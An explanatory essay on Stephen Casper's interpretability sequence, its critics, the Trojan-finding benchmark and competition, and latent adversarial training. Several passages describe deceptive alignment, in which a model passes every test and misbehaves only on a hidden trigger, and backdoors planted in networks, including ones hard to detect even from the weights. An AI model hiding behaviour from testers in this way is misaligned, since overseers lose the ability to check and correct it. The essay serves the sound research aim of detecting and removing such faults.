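# The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence: Stephen Casper's case for judging interpretability by its usefulness

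## What does the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence argue?

*The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) is a series of posts that Stephen Casper wrote as a PhD student at MIT and published on the Alignment Forum, a website for research into making advanced AI safe. The posts are about interpretability, which is research that tries to describe or predict what a trained AI model does and why. Casper argues that such research should produce tools that help engineers find and fix faults in models, and that by early 2023 it had produced few.

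### Background

These models are neural networks, which consist of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron adds up the numbers it receives from the previous layer, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result called its activation. Training adjusts these weights, often billions of them, until the network's outputs are mostly right on a large set of examples. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, the people who train a network can read every number in it and still not know how it gets from a question to an answer.

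Developers usually check a network on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training. A good score shows little more than that the network handles inputs like those in the set. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass around them can score perfectly if every cow in the test photographs stands on grass. In the opening post, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), Casper writes that test sets often reward such shortcuts, along with biases and deception. Any evaluation short of deployment is only a proxy for how a system will perform in use. Casper thinks interpretability tools are valuable mainly because they allow open-ended evaluation, in which people can look for problems that nobody thought to test for.

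Some faults could escape any test set. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training and testing while hiding faults that appear later. Casper gave an extreme example, which he credited to the researcher Paul Christiano, on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research that Daniel Filan hosts. Imagine a system that behaves perfectly until the factors of one enormous number, RSA-2048, turn up in its input. Factoring that number is so hard that no tester could supply the trigger, so the system would pass every test and misbehave years later, in use. Someone who could look inside the network might still find the part that checks for the factors. This is much of the appeal of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model by the computations its internal parts carry out. (Casper uses "deceptive alignment" more broadly than most. On his reading it covers any bad behaviour that only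 rare, hard-to-find inputs set off, whether or not the model is actively hiding anything.)

The first post appeared on 9 February 2023, and Casper planned to add another every day or so. EIS I and II lay the foundations, including what "interpretability" should cover. EIS III to VII critique the field at large, one popular family of methods, and then the AI safety community's own work, especially on mechanistic interpretability. EIS VIII to X connect interpretability with deceptive alignment, inputs designed to fool models, and several neighbouring fields. EIS XI sets out a research agenda, and EIS XII summarises the sequence. Casper has since added three more posts.

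### The thesis

The argument of EIS I goes roughly like this:

1. Making AI safe is, at its core, an engineering problem.
2. One of the main goals of interpretability research is to help make AI safe.
3. The literature is large, yet engineers have got few useful tools out of it.
4. So the field is not very productive, and more of its work should aim at tools that are useful in practice.

Casper adds that the field "may be on course to stay this way". He calls the wording "intentionally baitey" and promises nuance in later posts. He also accepts that purely exploratory work is good and necessary, so his objection is to how much of the field's work is exploratory. When a commenter worried that better tools might also speed up dangerous AI development, Casper replied that by engineering relevance he mostly meant "fairly simple debugging work", which wouldn't require record-breaking performance.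 This modest standard arguably strengthens his complaint, since a field that had produced thousands of papers might be expected to help with simple debugging.

Casper's total of 5,199 papers is a poor basis for judging how productive the field has been, though, because many of those papers were presumably never meant to give engineers a debugging tool. The figure comes from a dataset that Jacovi (2023) describes in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*. Jacovi searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "explainability" and "saliency", then added papers from curated lists and citations. The search was deliberately broad and included work from medicine, law, psychology, business and philosophy. A fairer basis is the 2022 survey by Casper and several colleagues, also cited in EIS I, which covers more than 300 works on the inner workings of networks.

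EIS I mostly asserts that there is a shortage of tools and leaves the argument to later posts. Casper put the point more mildly on AXRP, telling Filan that good proofs of concept existed but were the exception. He had compiled a list of papers whose methods looked competitive for diagnosing or debugging models. He remembered 21 or 22 entries, most of them from outside the AI safety interpretability community, and called the list subjective and incomplete.

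A field can also be productive without making tools. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how far interpretability and analysis research influences the wider study of language models. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers around two leading conferences and surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners. Among respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed their view of what models can and cannot do. Only nine of the 138 said it had no effect on their work. The survey probably overstates the field's influence, since the organisers advertised it partly through their own networks. Even so, respondents thought interpretability mattered less to the engineering of large language models than to any of the other four areas in the survey, and 31% rated it unimportant there. The most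 influential papers from outside the field tended to cite interpretability findings without building on them.

Others do learn from the research, but "not very productive" looks about right if it means that the people who build models get little practical help from it. Casper's argument depends only on that claim. The argument has also become less provocative with time. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make the very similar case that researchers should judge interpretability by whether its insights lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. Like Casper, they say they do not want to play down exploratory research.

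In a comment on EIS I, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the research group Redwood Research, instead challenged Casper's starting point. Casper had written that the importance of interpretability tools was very uncontroversial within the AI safety community. Greenblatt doubted this for mechanistic interpretability. He thought there was a plausible argument that anything beyond training an AI and running it would end up irrelevant. He agreed that interpretability would very likely be useful if it meant understanding what an AI is doing by any means. How much the two disagree therefore depends largely on the definition of interpretability, which Casper takes up in his second post.

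### Basic science or applications?

Filan asked why Casper put less weight than others on basic discoveries about networks. Casper gave three reasons. First, highly capable AI might arrive soon, in which case many people should already be working on tools to evaluate it. Second, the field needs a mix of basic and applied work, and he judged that the "lion's share" of interpretability research in AI safety was going to basic understanding, so he wanted to shift the field back towards the middle. Third, exploration can be valuable, but it is hard to know whether the field is making progress until someone applies the results.

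The argument from urgency depends on a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. The argument from balance depends on Casper's impression of how research is split between basic and applied work, and it would no longer hold if enough researchers took his advice. The argument that the field needs a signal of progress seems the strongest of the three, because it would hold even if advanced AI were decades away and the mix of research were ideal. Casper acknowledged that benchmarks and real-world uses can also give unclear signals, but he thought these were easier to interpret than the signals from exploration alone.

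Filan then described an alternative to training a model and inspecting it afterwards. Researchers might develop a theory of deep learning good enough to predict what a given learning method will produce from given data, which would reduce the need to interpret individual networks.

Casper doubted this because of the record, though he had no argument against it in principle. Deep learning as a whole had advanced much more through experiment than through theory. Interpretability had been popular among AI safety researchers since about 2017, and the hopes for basic science were much the same then as in 2023. In between, he had seen no "particularly remarkable forms of progress", though he conceded that this was a very general claim.

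The claim also covers only roughly six years, a short time for a science. Later in the same interview, Casper called interpretability new and perhaps still "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not yet settled what they were looking for, and said its shortage of tools was to be expected. That is slightly at odds with treating slow progress as a reason against basic work.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists counterexamples in which analysis led to better models. The earliest is from 2013, a decade before Casper's posts, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for tracing a network's output back to parts of its input and used it to find an image classifier that matched or beat the best of its day. Potts compares AI researchers who see no need for theory to structural engineers who see no need for models of wind shear. However, he largely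 agrees with Casper about safety, where he says he still has no success story to point to.

Three weeks after the podcast, Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic argued for the opposite policy in an informal essay, *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023). He argues that a young field learns more when researchers follow their curiosity than when they work backwards from safety goals, because researchers who look for something in particular in a neural network are easily misled. For example, a researcher looking for a "dog head detector" in a network that recognises dogs in photographs may seem to find one in a layer that has none, because the layer contains separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very accurately. Olah proposes starting from the smallest parts of the network and building upwards, so that researchers have something firm to check larger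 claims against.

This is a danger for anyone in a hurry to build tools, but it does not obviously favour exploration over practical tests. Trying to predict or change a network's behaviour on unusual pictures is a good way to find out whether a supposed dog head detector is only responding to a snout and some fur.

### Could a sound plan explain the missing tools?

The most useful objection in the comments under EIS I was to the inference from "few tools" to "not very productive". Greenblatt suggested three explanations for the absence of tools. There might be a clear, well-argued plan for reducing the risk of catastrophe from AI, with some parts not yet built. Researchers might have only a rough sense that this sort of work has to help eventually. Or they might be doing it for other reasons, because it is interesting, prestigious or paid.

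If the first explanation were the main one, Greenblatt would not be particularly worried. Unfinished work can be well planned and on schedule before it is useful. The rough hunch worried him more, because it could lead people to put their effort in the wrong places without easily noticing. He thought such reasons were very common among people who worked on interpretability to reduce catastrophic risk, although he would not say that the bet was a bad one. His comment therefore disputes Casper's inference but supports much of his conclusion.

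Casper found the idea of an unfinished plan plausible, but he knew of no detailed example and asked for one. Neel Nanda and Lawrence Chan, both interpretability researchers, pointed to Anthropic's work on superposition. In superposition, a network stores more features (properties of the input, such as "contains a cat") than it has dimensions, so features overlap and one neuron may respond to both cats and cars. Nanda thought researchers had to solve or understand superposition before they could properly analyze the computations inside language models. Chan said superposition almost entirely blocks the standard approach of treating each feature as its own direction in the network's activations.

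Casper did not answer either of them in the thread. When he discussed superposition with Filan that spring, he complained instead that mainstream researchers had long studied much the same problem under the name "disentanglement", and that the safety community risked repeating their work. He may well be right, but repeated work can still be a necessary part of a plan.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had already published a version of the plan in *Toy Models of Superposition*, five months before EIS I. Most of their work concerns very small networks. In one, a layer with only two dimensions came to store five features, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, once each feature was absent from about 90% of the inputs. They also explain why this matters for safety. People would like to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive them, which requires accounting for everything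 the model might do. A complete list of the model's features would be a large step towards that confidence, because researchers could then check whether the machinery for a given behaviour exists. If each neuron stood for one feature, researchers could simply list the neurons. But superposition makes features overlap across neurons, so researchers must first find a way to separate them.

This proposal is more than a hunch, because it names a goal, the obstacle in the way and the part still to be built. But it falls short of the well-argued plan Greenblatt had in mind, which would include some reason to think the missing parts were achievable. Olah, a co-author, called it "vague" and "highly speculative" and gave it a significant chance of failing. Researchers also still lack the complete list. According to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, researchers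 can now extract very large dictionaries of candidate features, but these are not yet a reliable inventory of what a trained model represents.

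## What counts as interpretability, and how should a tool be judged?

Casper's second post, *EIS II* (2023), opens with a parable based on a real failure. In 2015, users found that Google's image-recognition software often labelled Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers who want to fix it. Alice, a very skilled mechanistic interpretability researcher, finds neurons and weights that seem to process the faces and bodies of humans and gorillas. She publishes a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. When another researcher edits the network in the way her hypothesis suggests, it starts labelling many gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks. He looks at the training photographs, notices that very few show Black people, and suggests retraining the network on more representative data. This mostly fixes the problem, without side effects.

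Casper chose both endings, so the parable illustrates his point but doesn't prove it. A commenter noted that Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. This took neither Alice's skill nor Bob's data, and it stopped the offensive labels. It also left the software unable to recognise gorillas, so whether it was a good fix depends on what people wanted the software for.

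### Does the definition matter?

Casper had drafted a definition for the post: an interpretability tool is any method that lets people better predict or describe something new about a system. He still thought this was acceptable, but he had stopped caring about any particular definition, because "interpretability" is "not a term of any fundamental importance to an engineer". He lists five findings that someone might report about a model:

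- It handles 85% of the data correctly.
- It fails on a certain input after a certain small disturbance.
- It loses only 2% of its performance when someone removes 90% of its weights.
- It probably has a particular bias, because its training data does.
- It seems to have a circuit of certain neurons and weights that is responsible for a certain behaviour.

Casper treats all five as the same kind of thing, though many researchers would call only the circuit finding interpretability. He calls interpretability tools "entirely fungible" (interchangeable) with other ways of describing, evaluating and debugging models. He takes his main argument from Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020). People usually want an interpretation in order to do something else, such as remove a bias, and they may be able to do that without interpreting anything. Krishnan writes that focusing on interpretability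 "artificially constrains the solution space", because it treats one possible solution as the problem.

This is a good argument for starting from the goal, but "fungible" is too strong if it means that any of these methods can replace any other. Ordinary testing would never expose the model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048, and measuring accuracy doesn't require a circuit diagram. More plausibly, several methods can often do the same job, and an engineer should use whichever does it best.

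In the comments, Greenblatt asked for examples of alignment research that would not count as interpretability on this view. Casper replied that he considered most alignment research interchangeable with interpretability, except for most work on "outer alignment", which is about specifying the right goals for an AI system. Greenblatt's worry seems right as a point about language, since a word that covers test scores, pruning and circuit analysis is not very informative. The broad meaning also contradicts Casper's own complaint that interpretability has produced few useful tools for engineers, because if testing counts, interpretability has produced some of their most useful ones. His complaint needs the narrower, everyday meaning, though the broad one is useful for choosing what to compare a new tool with.

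### Should young methods get a gentler curve?

Casper's practical rule is not to "grade different classes of solutions each on different curves". An analysis shouldn't be rated higher because it was difficult or would make a better paper than Bob's advice. Casper accepts that work like Alice's could lead to more useful insights later, but in this case her approach did worse than the simple one.

He ended the post by asking readers for other examples of techniques that people judge by different standards, and one commenter suggested electric cars. Early models were worse than petrol cars in every respect except theoretical promise, and people judged them separately, as motor sport still does with Formula E. Most people are now impressed by electric cars, so perhaps it was worth judging the early ones leniently.

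Current performance is a poor guide to what is worth developing, as the commenter says, but Casper is right about what to use today. His rule also helps people who are willing to wait for a method to improve. Someone deciding whether to back electric cars would want to compare their range and price with those of petrol cars, to see how far behind they were and whether they were catching up. Potts wrote in August 2025 that interpretability's success stories were "rising fast". If so, that is a reason for patience, but telling whether the new methods are closing the gap with the old ones requires a shared measure.

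### Three kinds of evidence

Later in the sequence, Casper distinguishes three ways of evaluating an interpretation: by intuition, by weak or ad hoc tests, and by useful tasks. A researcher who generates the picture that most excites a neuron and thinks it looks like a dog is relying on intuition. The guess may be reasonable, but Casper complains that researchers often treat such hypotheses as conclusions. The researcher might then run some photographs through the network and find that the neuron responds to dogs. Casper considers this test too weak, because a neuron can respond to dogs while doing something much more complicated. He is satisfied only when the researcher uses the interpretation, for example by removing the neuron and checking how the network's behaviour changes.

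Relying on intuition also favours methods that explain simple things well, since people readily grasp those explanations. Ad hoc tests let each team choose a measure that makes its own method look good. Casper admits that he and his co-authors relied entirely on proxy measures in an earlier paper about clusters of neurons. To avoid hand-picking examples, he searched the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, for "interpretability" in the title. He found four, and judged that none had evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. The search was a fair way to choose papers, but four are weak evidence about a field with thousands.

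Casper names three tasks that would count as useful:

1. Predicting how a model will handle unusual inputs.
2. Controlling what a model does by guiding edits to it.
3. Replacing a model with a simpler program that people have reverse-engineered from it.

He says these cover the options because one can work with a system's inputs, work on the system itself, or replace it. In each case the tool has to be competitive with other ways of doing the same task. Five kinds of evidence supported Alice's hypothesis, but it still failed as a guide to editing.

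### A benchmark with planted faults

Interpretations of an ordinary network are hard to check because nobody has a list of its faults. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore planted faults themselves. They gave an image classifier 12 Trojans, each of which makes a rare trigger in the input cause a chosen wrong output. Then they measured how well various tools revealed the triggers.

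Filan asked why Casper and his colleagues had chosen Trojans over, say, predicting whether a language model can solve maths problems. Casper said that the right answer is known, that researchers can choose any trigger they like, and that the task resembles ordinary debugging, where a network has often learned a misleading association from its data.

The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of a collection called ImageNet. The team altered or relabelled a small fraction of the training images and trained the network on the result. It planted four Trojans of each type:

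- **Patch:** a small picture pasted onto the photograph. With a smiley emoji on it, any photograph becomes a "bullfrog".
- **Style:** the whole photograph redrawn in the texture of something else. Elephant skin turns anything into "ice cream".
- **Natural feature:** an ordinary object that happens to be in the photograph. A fork makes the network answer "cicada".

Half of the patch and style Trojans worked only on one kind of photograph. A green star, for example, produced "orangutan" only on a picture of a wallet. On images kept out of training, the patch triggers worked 92% to 98% of the time, the style triggers 82% to 100%, and the natural-feature triggers only 31% to 43%. Casper explained to Filan that the team's software for finding forks and other objects was imperfect, and that such objects vary in shape and position. He still thought these Trojans were the most relevant to practical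 debugging, because an ordinary network learns to associate forks with food in the same way.

### Saliency methods

The team first tried 16 feature attribution methods, also called saliency methods, which mark the parts of an input that a model's output depended on. They ran each method on 100 photographs with trigger patches and measured how closely the marked areas matched the patch's location. They compared the results with those of a simple edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network. Most of the methods had difficulty beating it, and only occlusion, which covers up parts of the image to see how the output changes, did so consistently.

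Filan thought this was a strange way to look for Trojans, since a saliency method can reveal a trigger only if someone already has a picture containing it. Casper agreed and considered this the more damning point, because an engineer with such pictures would probably spot a smiley face sooner by just looking at them. Casper and colleagues' paper also cites a task from Nguyen and colleagues (2021) on which people did worse with saliency methods than with example images.

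Casper suggested that these methods might still help in court, for instance to establish whether a hiring system had based a decision on an applicant's race. Filan found an earlier legal example, about a self-driving car, a bit tenuous. Elsewhere in the sequence, Casper also says that developers can use saliency maps during training to make a network harder to fool. On the benchmark's website, Casper and colleagues note that the poor scores don't necessarily make the methods useless, although an edge detector is not a hard baseline to beat.

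The criticism that an engineer could just look at the data seems a stronger objection than the test scores, because even a perfect saliency method would not help with a trigger that nobody had photographed yet.

### Feature synthesis methods

Feature synthesis methods generate new inputs to show what makes a model respond in a certain way, so they don't need a picture of the trigger. The team tested seven existing methods and two new ones.

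Feature visualisation adjusts an image until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. The team applied it to the output neuron for the Trojan's target, such as "cicada", and to inner neurons that feed into it, using two ways of encoding the image (Fourier and CPPN). TABOR, which was designed for Trojans, tries to reconstruct the trigger directly. An adversarial patch is a small picture optimised to make the network give the target answer wherever the patch appears in an image. Robust feature-level adversaries are patches made with an image generator, which tends to make them more recognisable. One of the team's new methods retrains the generator to produce many patches. The other, SNAFUE, starts from such patches and searches about 265,000 natural images for ones the network represents similarly.

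To score the tools, the team surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw ten pictures per Trojan from a single tool, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine tools. Participants picked each Trojan's trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four Trojans of each type.

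| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons (Fourier) | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron (Fourier) | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons (CPPN) | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron (CPPN) | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
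| Robust feature-level adversaries, original | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Robust feature-level adversaries, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The best single tool scored 47%, and combining all nine raised this only to 49%, not a statistically significant gain. Casper and colleagues still conclude that researchers should build a toolbox instead of looking for one best method. The better evidence for this is how unevenly the tools performed. For example, 98% of respondents identified the fork with the original feature-level adversaries but only 1% did with the retrained generator, even though the retrained generator did better on the apple.

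Trojans that the network had learned more firmly were not reliably easier for people to find. Natural features were the weakest triggers and the easiest to identify, while no tool did well on the styles, which the network had learned almost perfectly. Pictures of inner neurons did no better than pictures of the output neuron, and with the CPPN encoding they did clearly worse. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that pictures of individual inner neurons also show a lot of irrelevant things. This is a problem for anyone hoping to understand a whole network by studying neurons one at a time.

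### Was the test fair?

Filan doubted that we should expect synthesis methods to find Trojans at all. Suppose 1% of the training pictures labelled "dog" were actually pictures of his grinning face. A tool that shows what makes the network answer "dog" should still produce a dog, since that is the usual reason for the answer. Casper replied that these methods can at least reveal behaviour on inputs outside the available data. He conceded that their searches are not exhaustive and could miss the most insidious failures. He added that the better tools rely on generators trained on ordinary images, which may make them worse at finding very strange triggers. His reply answers a slightly different question from Filan's, because a tool can describe a network's normal behaviour correctly and still score badly on finding Trojans. A low score is therefore better evidence that a tool is bad at finding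 rare faults than that its pictures are wrong.

Filan also asked about the respondents, who were English-speaking online workers. The survey didn't explain how the tools worked, and he thought people who understood them might do better. Casper agreed that this was an important gap. The retrained generator's pictures for the fork looked like a pile of spaghetti in front of grey stripes, and respondents chose "bowl". Casper thought he would have recognised the stripes as the tines of a fork. However, when he had informally shown a few Trojans to Filan and others, they typically identified about two out of four. He concluded that the survey results were probably a lower bound on what the tools could do.

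Other features of the test make it easier than real debugging. The respondents chose from eight options, which an engineer would not have, and networks tend to learn Trojans as unusually strong associations. Casper and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

By Casper's own rule, the benchmark also lacks an important competitor, Bob. The team relabelled about one in 1,500 images for each natural feature. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.3 million images, so the "cicada" folder would have gained roughly 850 pictures containing forks, alongside at most 1,300 real cicadas. Anyone who opened the folder would have found the fault in minutes. In the benchmark's scenario, the engineer doesn't have the training data, which is realistic for a model that someone else trained. But the scores only compare the tools with each other and with guessing, so they don't show whether the tools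 beat inspecting the training data when that is possible.

### The follow-up competition

Casper mentioned during the interview that the benchmark would soon become a competition. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023) offered $4,000 for the new method that most improved on the 49% record, as measured by the same kind of survey. In a harder challenge, entrants had to find the triggers of four secret natural-feature Trojans by any means, without multiple-choice options.

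*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved version of the retrained generator. The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, two of the five entries found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon. These results are better evidence of practical value than the survey, because the entrants had to name the triggers themselves. The network had also learned these Trojans weakly. The chair, for example, worked only 18% of the time.

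The competition partly supported Filan's worry about the dogs. The entrants Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the network's score for a class tended to bring out the class's normal features and hide subtler ones such as Trojans. Other teams avoided this by penalising pictures that resembled the target class. Nobody solved the style triggers, and it is unclear whether the tools fail to capture a style or people fail to recognise it in the pictures.

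Yun's team and Angus Nicolson submitted the two entries that found all four secret triggers, and both entries compared the sabotaged network with a clean one. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, uses only a concept's name to estimate how sensitive a network is to that concept, then lists the concepts to which the sabotaged network is more sensitive than the clean one. This comparison would suit a developer who has adapted an existing model and still has the original, but it would be impossible for someone who has only the suspect network.

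## What research did Casper propose?

In *EIS XI* (2023), the post that sets out his agenda, Casper says that safety researchers should stop looking for a "silver bullet" and aim for a toolbox. Every interpretability tool favours some kinds of explanation over others, so no single one will suit every problem, and few of them interfere with each other. But he doesn't welcome every new tool, because running more tools on a model adds to the "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to make an AI system safe. The best additions would need few resources, be easy to automate and have already worked on tasks that matter to engineers.

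He also wants researchers to judge their work by how much it improves safety relative to capabilities (what AI systems can do), because faster progress in capabilities leaves less time for safety research and regulation. In an example he takes from Hendrycks and Woodside (2022), networks that do better at their main task also tend to be better at noticing unusual inputs. A researcher who helps a network notice unusual inputs only by making it better overall has added no safety beyond what ordinary progress would have brought. This standard is sensible but hard to apply, since a tool that helps engineers fix faults will usually also make the model more useful.

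### The agenda

Casper thinks rigorous benchmarks may be one of the most important and neglected needs in the field. He wants them for each of his three useful tasks. The Trojan benchmark tests prediction, and others could ask researchers to remove a Trojan cleanly or to recover the function that someone used to train a network. He knew of almost no benchmarks that involved language models. He also wants to automate the marking, because paying people to look at pictures was slow and expensive. He and his colleagues had tried replacing the people with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, but it did poorly.

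Finding faults in deployed systems would be better still. Researchers can't pick a convenient problem there, and they have to compete with every other way of finding faults. A verified fault in a real product is also hard to dismiss. Casper's model for this work is Rando and colleagues (2022), who found problems with the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Casper accepts exploratory work, which might lead to new tools, as long as it doesn't dominate. He particularly recommends studying interpretability alongside related subjects such as compression, biological brains and adversarial inputs (inputs designed to fool a model). For instance, networks that are harder to fool tend to be easier to interpret.

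The direction Casper finds most compelling is studying how existing tools work together. Image recognition improved quickly because researchers combined many techniques, and Hessel and colleagues (2017) greatly improved a reinforcement learning method just by combining known tricks. Casper would like researchers to combine training methods that make a network more readable with tools that examine it after training. The examples from other fields support the idea better than his own Trojan benchmark, where combining the tools barely helped.

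The two most ambitious proposals are latent adversarial training and automatically translating networks into programs. Both involve working on a network's internals.

### Why automate mechanistic interpretability?

Casper told Filan that mechanistic interpretability has two steps. A researcher forms a hypothesis about the computation inside a network, perhaps as a diagram or a rough program, and then tests how well it matches what the network does. Casper thought testing the hypothesis was tractable. One method is causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap a network's activations for activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies the swap should make no difference. If the outputs change a lot, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

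Coming up with the hypothesis is much harder. Casper compared it to three old computer science problems, depending on what the researcher starts from. Writing a program from a description of the task is program synthesis, working one out from example inputs and outputs is program induction, and starting from the network's weights is like translating between programming languages. He thought researchers had avoided the difficulty by choosing tasks so simple that people could guess the answer. He argued that automating the search for hypotheses was the only mechanistic work the AI safety community should prioritise.

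People may also be unable to see everything a network uses. Casper described a 2019 experiment in which researchers altered images very slightly to fool a network, then labelled each image with the network's wrong answer. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained on these images did well on ordinary ones, so the patterns people couldn't see must have carried real information. Filan suggested that such patterns might be like a puzzling regularity in mathematics that makes sense once somebody proves the right theorem. Casper accepted this, but thought the explanations would need new basic concepts and probably a lot of automation.

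Filan was more hopeful about finding hypotheses, because researchers know the task, have examples and can read every weight. Casper agreed that this helps in practice, but he knew of no reason why it would get around the proofs that these problems are hard. Filan also pointed to type checkers, which catch certain errors in a program without a full analysis of what the program does. Casper liked the idea of a similar tool to flag parts of a network for closer study, such as those that handle unusual inputs. He knew of few examples, so he wouldn't say he had a lot of faith in it. Still, this seems the most useful of Filan's replies, since an engineer rarely needs to translate a whole network to find one fault.

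Casper and Filan then discussed Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Filan concluded that people should try to build networks that are easier to analyse than arbitrary programs. He also mentioned a result he had heard from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that someone can plant a Trojan in a two-layer network so that finding it is as hard as solving a difficult graph problem. Casper assumed that this applied only to people who couldn't see the weights, but Filan said it holds even for people who can. Casper argues that examining a network's internals offers a way to find faults that testing can't, but this result means that it may fail in the worst case.

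Casper was enthusiastic about building readable networks and thought the AI safety community did too little of it. Filan worried that networks might perform so well because nobody imposes a structure on them. Casper conceded that performance usually drops somewhat, but hoped researchers could find a "sweet spot" by combining the right methods.

### Two puzzles for mechanistic interpretability

Casper had already set a test of existing methods in the seventh post of the sequence. He published two small networks that he had trained on labels generated by secret rules, and challenged researchers to recover each rule and explain how the network worked. He wanted to try mechanistic interpretability on problems that its practitioners had not chosen themselves.

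One network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two groups. Casper gave a few hints, including a picture of a "1". Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, examined a layer of 200 neurons and generated images to show what activated each one. Many of these images looked like a "1" or its photographic negative. The researchers concluded that 48 neurons detected similarity to the "1" in the hint, 31 detected similarity to its negative, and the other 121 did nothing. The network put a picture in group 1 if either set of detectors responded strongly enough.

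To check this, they disabled the detectors for the negative. The network's performance fell to chance on pictures that resembled the negative and hardly changed on pictures that resembled the "1". When they applied causal scrubbing, 93% to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), Casper called this a clear win. His rule did put pictures in group 1 if they were very close to that "1" or very far from it. But the hint had revealed a lot. Another person found the rule just by playing with the model, without any mechanistic interpretability, as Bob might have done. Casper regretted the hint, although he was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it.

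The other network was a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the networks behind language models. It sorted pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 into two groups. Casper's rule for the correct answers was a messy combination of powers, square roots, remainders and thresholds. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had mostly memorised the pattern of shapes that these answers form on a grid of all the pairs, rather than learning the rule. Two simple filters, both of which a pair had to pass, reproduced 91.5% of the network's answers. The researchers argued that nobody could realistically recover the rule from the weights.

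Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not regard this as a failure, since they had explained most of what the network did. Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He agreed that it was no loss for the field in general, but he saw it as a counterexample to the hope that networks contain neat programs for researchers to find. It also made him more doubtful about "microscope AI", the idea of learning about the world by studying what a network has learned. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn seem to be right from an engineer's point of view, because an engineer wants to predict what the network will do, including its mistakes, and Casper's rule would not help much with that. His one fair complaint was that nobody had explained why the mistakes clustered near the curved edges of the shapes.

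Casper then argued that we should expect "very limited amounts of progress" from attempts to understand realistic models thoroughly. One tiny transformer is weak evidence for this, and he admitted that both puzzles were solved sooner than he had expected. The effort required is better evidence. Each puzzle took two fairly experienced researchers about 24 working hours, plus more days for the tests and the write-up. On the transformer, several methods failed before one worked.

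### Deception as a hidden trigger

In *EIS VIII* (2023), Casper explains why he uses "deceptive alignment" so broadly. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) originally defined it as the case where a model has a lasting goal of its own, understands that training selects for a different goal, and expects to be modified if it doesn't behave accordingly. These conditions are useful to anyone trying to prevent deception from arising. Someone who already has a faulty model can describe the problem more simply, as a trigger that is hard to find and probably a substantial amount of machinery inside the network that acts on it. This description also fits a Trojan, so Casper thinks research on finding and removing Trojans should apply to deceptive alignment too.

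Charlie Steiner, a commenter, doubted how much research on Trojans would help with detecting deception. He pointed out that most of it involves models that misbehave as soon as they see the trigger, whereas a deceptive AI might gather power gradually. Casper strongly agreed and added the point to the post. Steiner also noted that people looking for a Trojan in a classifier can start from the wrong answer it produces, but nobody has an equally clear description of deception. Casper replied that this might be the most important part of the problem, though he considered it separate from diagnosis and closer to specifying the right goals. In practice, diagnosis is hard to separate from specifying goals, because people can't search for deception without some idea of what counts as deception.

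### How latent adversarial training is meant to help

In ordinary adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. This can't help with the model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, since nobody can supply them. But suppose a single neuron inside the model switches on in response to the factors and triggers the bad behaviour. Developers could disturb the model's activations until that neuron switched on, as it would if the factors were present, and train the model to behave well anyway. In a real model, many neurons would probably share this role, but developers wouldn't need to know which ones because they can automate the search for harmful disturbances.

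Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, express this as an optimisation problem. Let *f* be the part of the network that turns an input *x* into activations, and *g* the part that turns activations into an output. Training then aims for

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

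where *θ* stands for the weights, *y* is the desired output and *L* measures how far the actual output is from it. For each example, the inner search looks for the most damaging disturbance *δ* up to a maximum size *ε*. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the damage.

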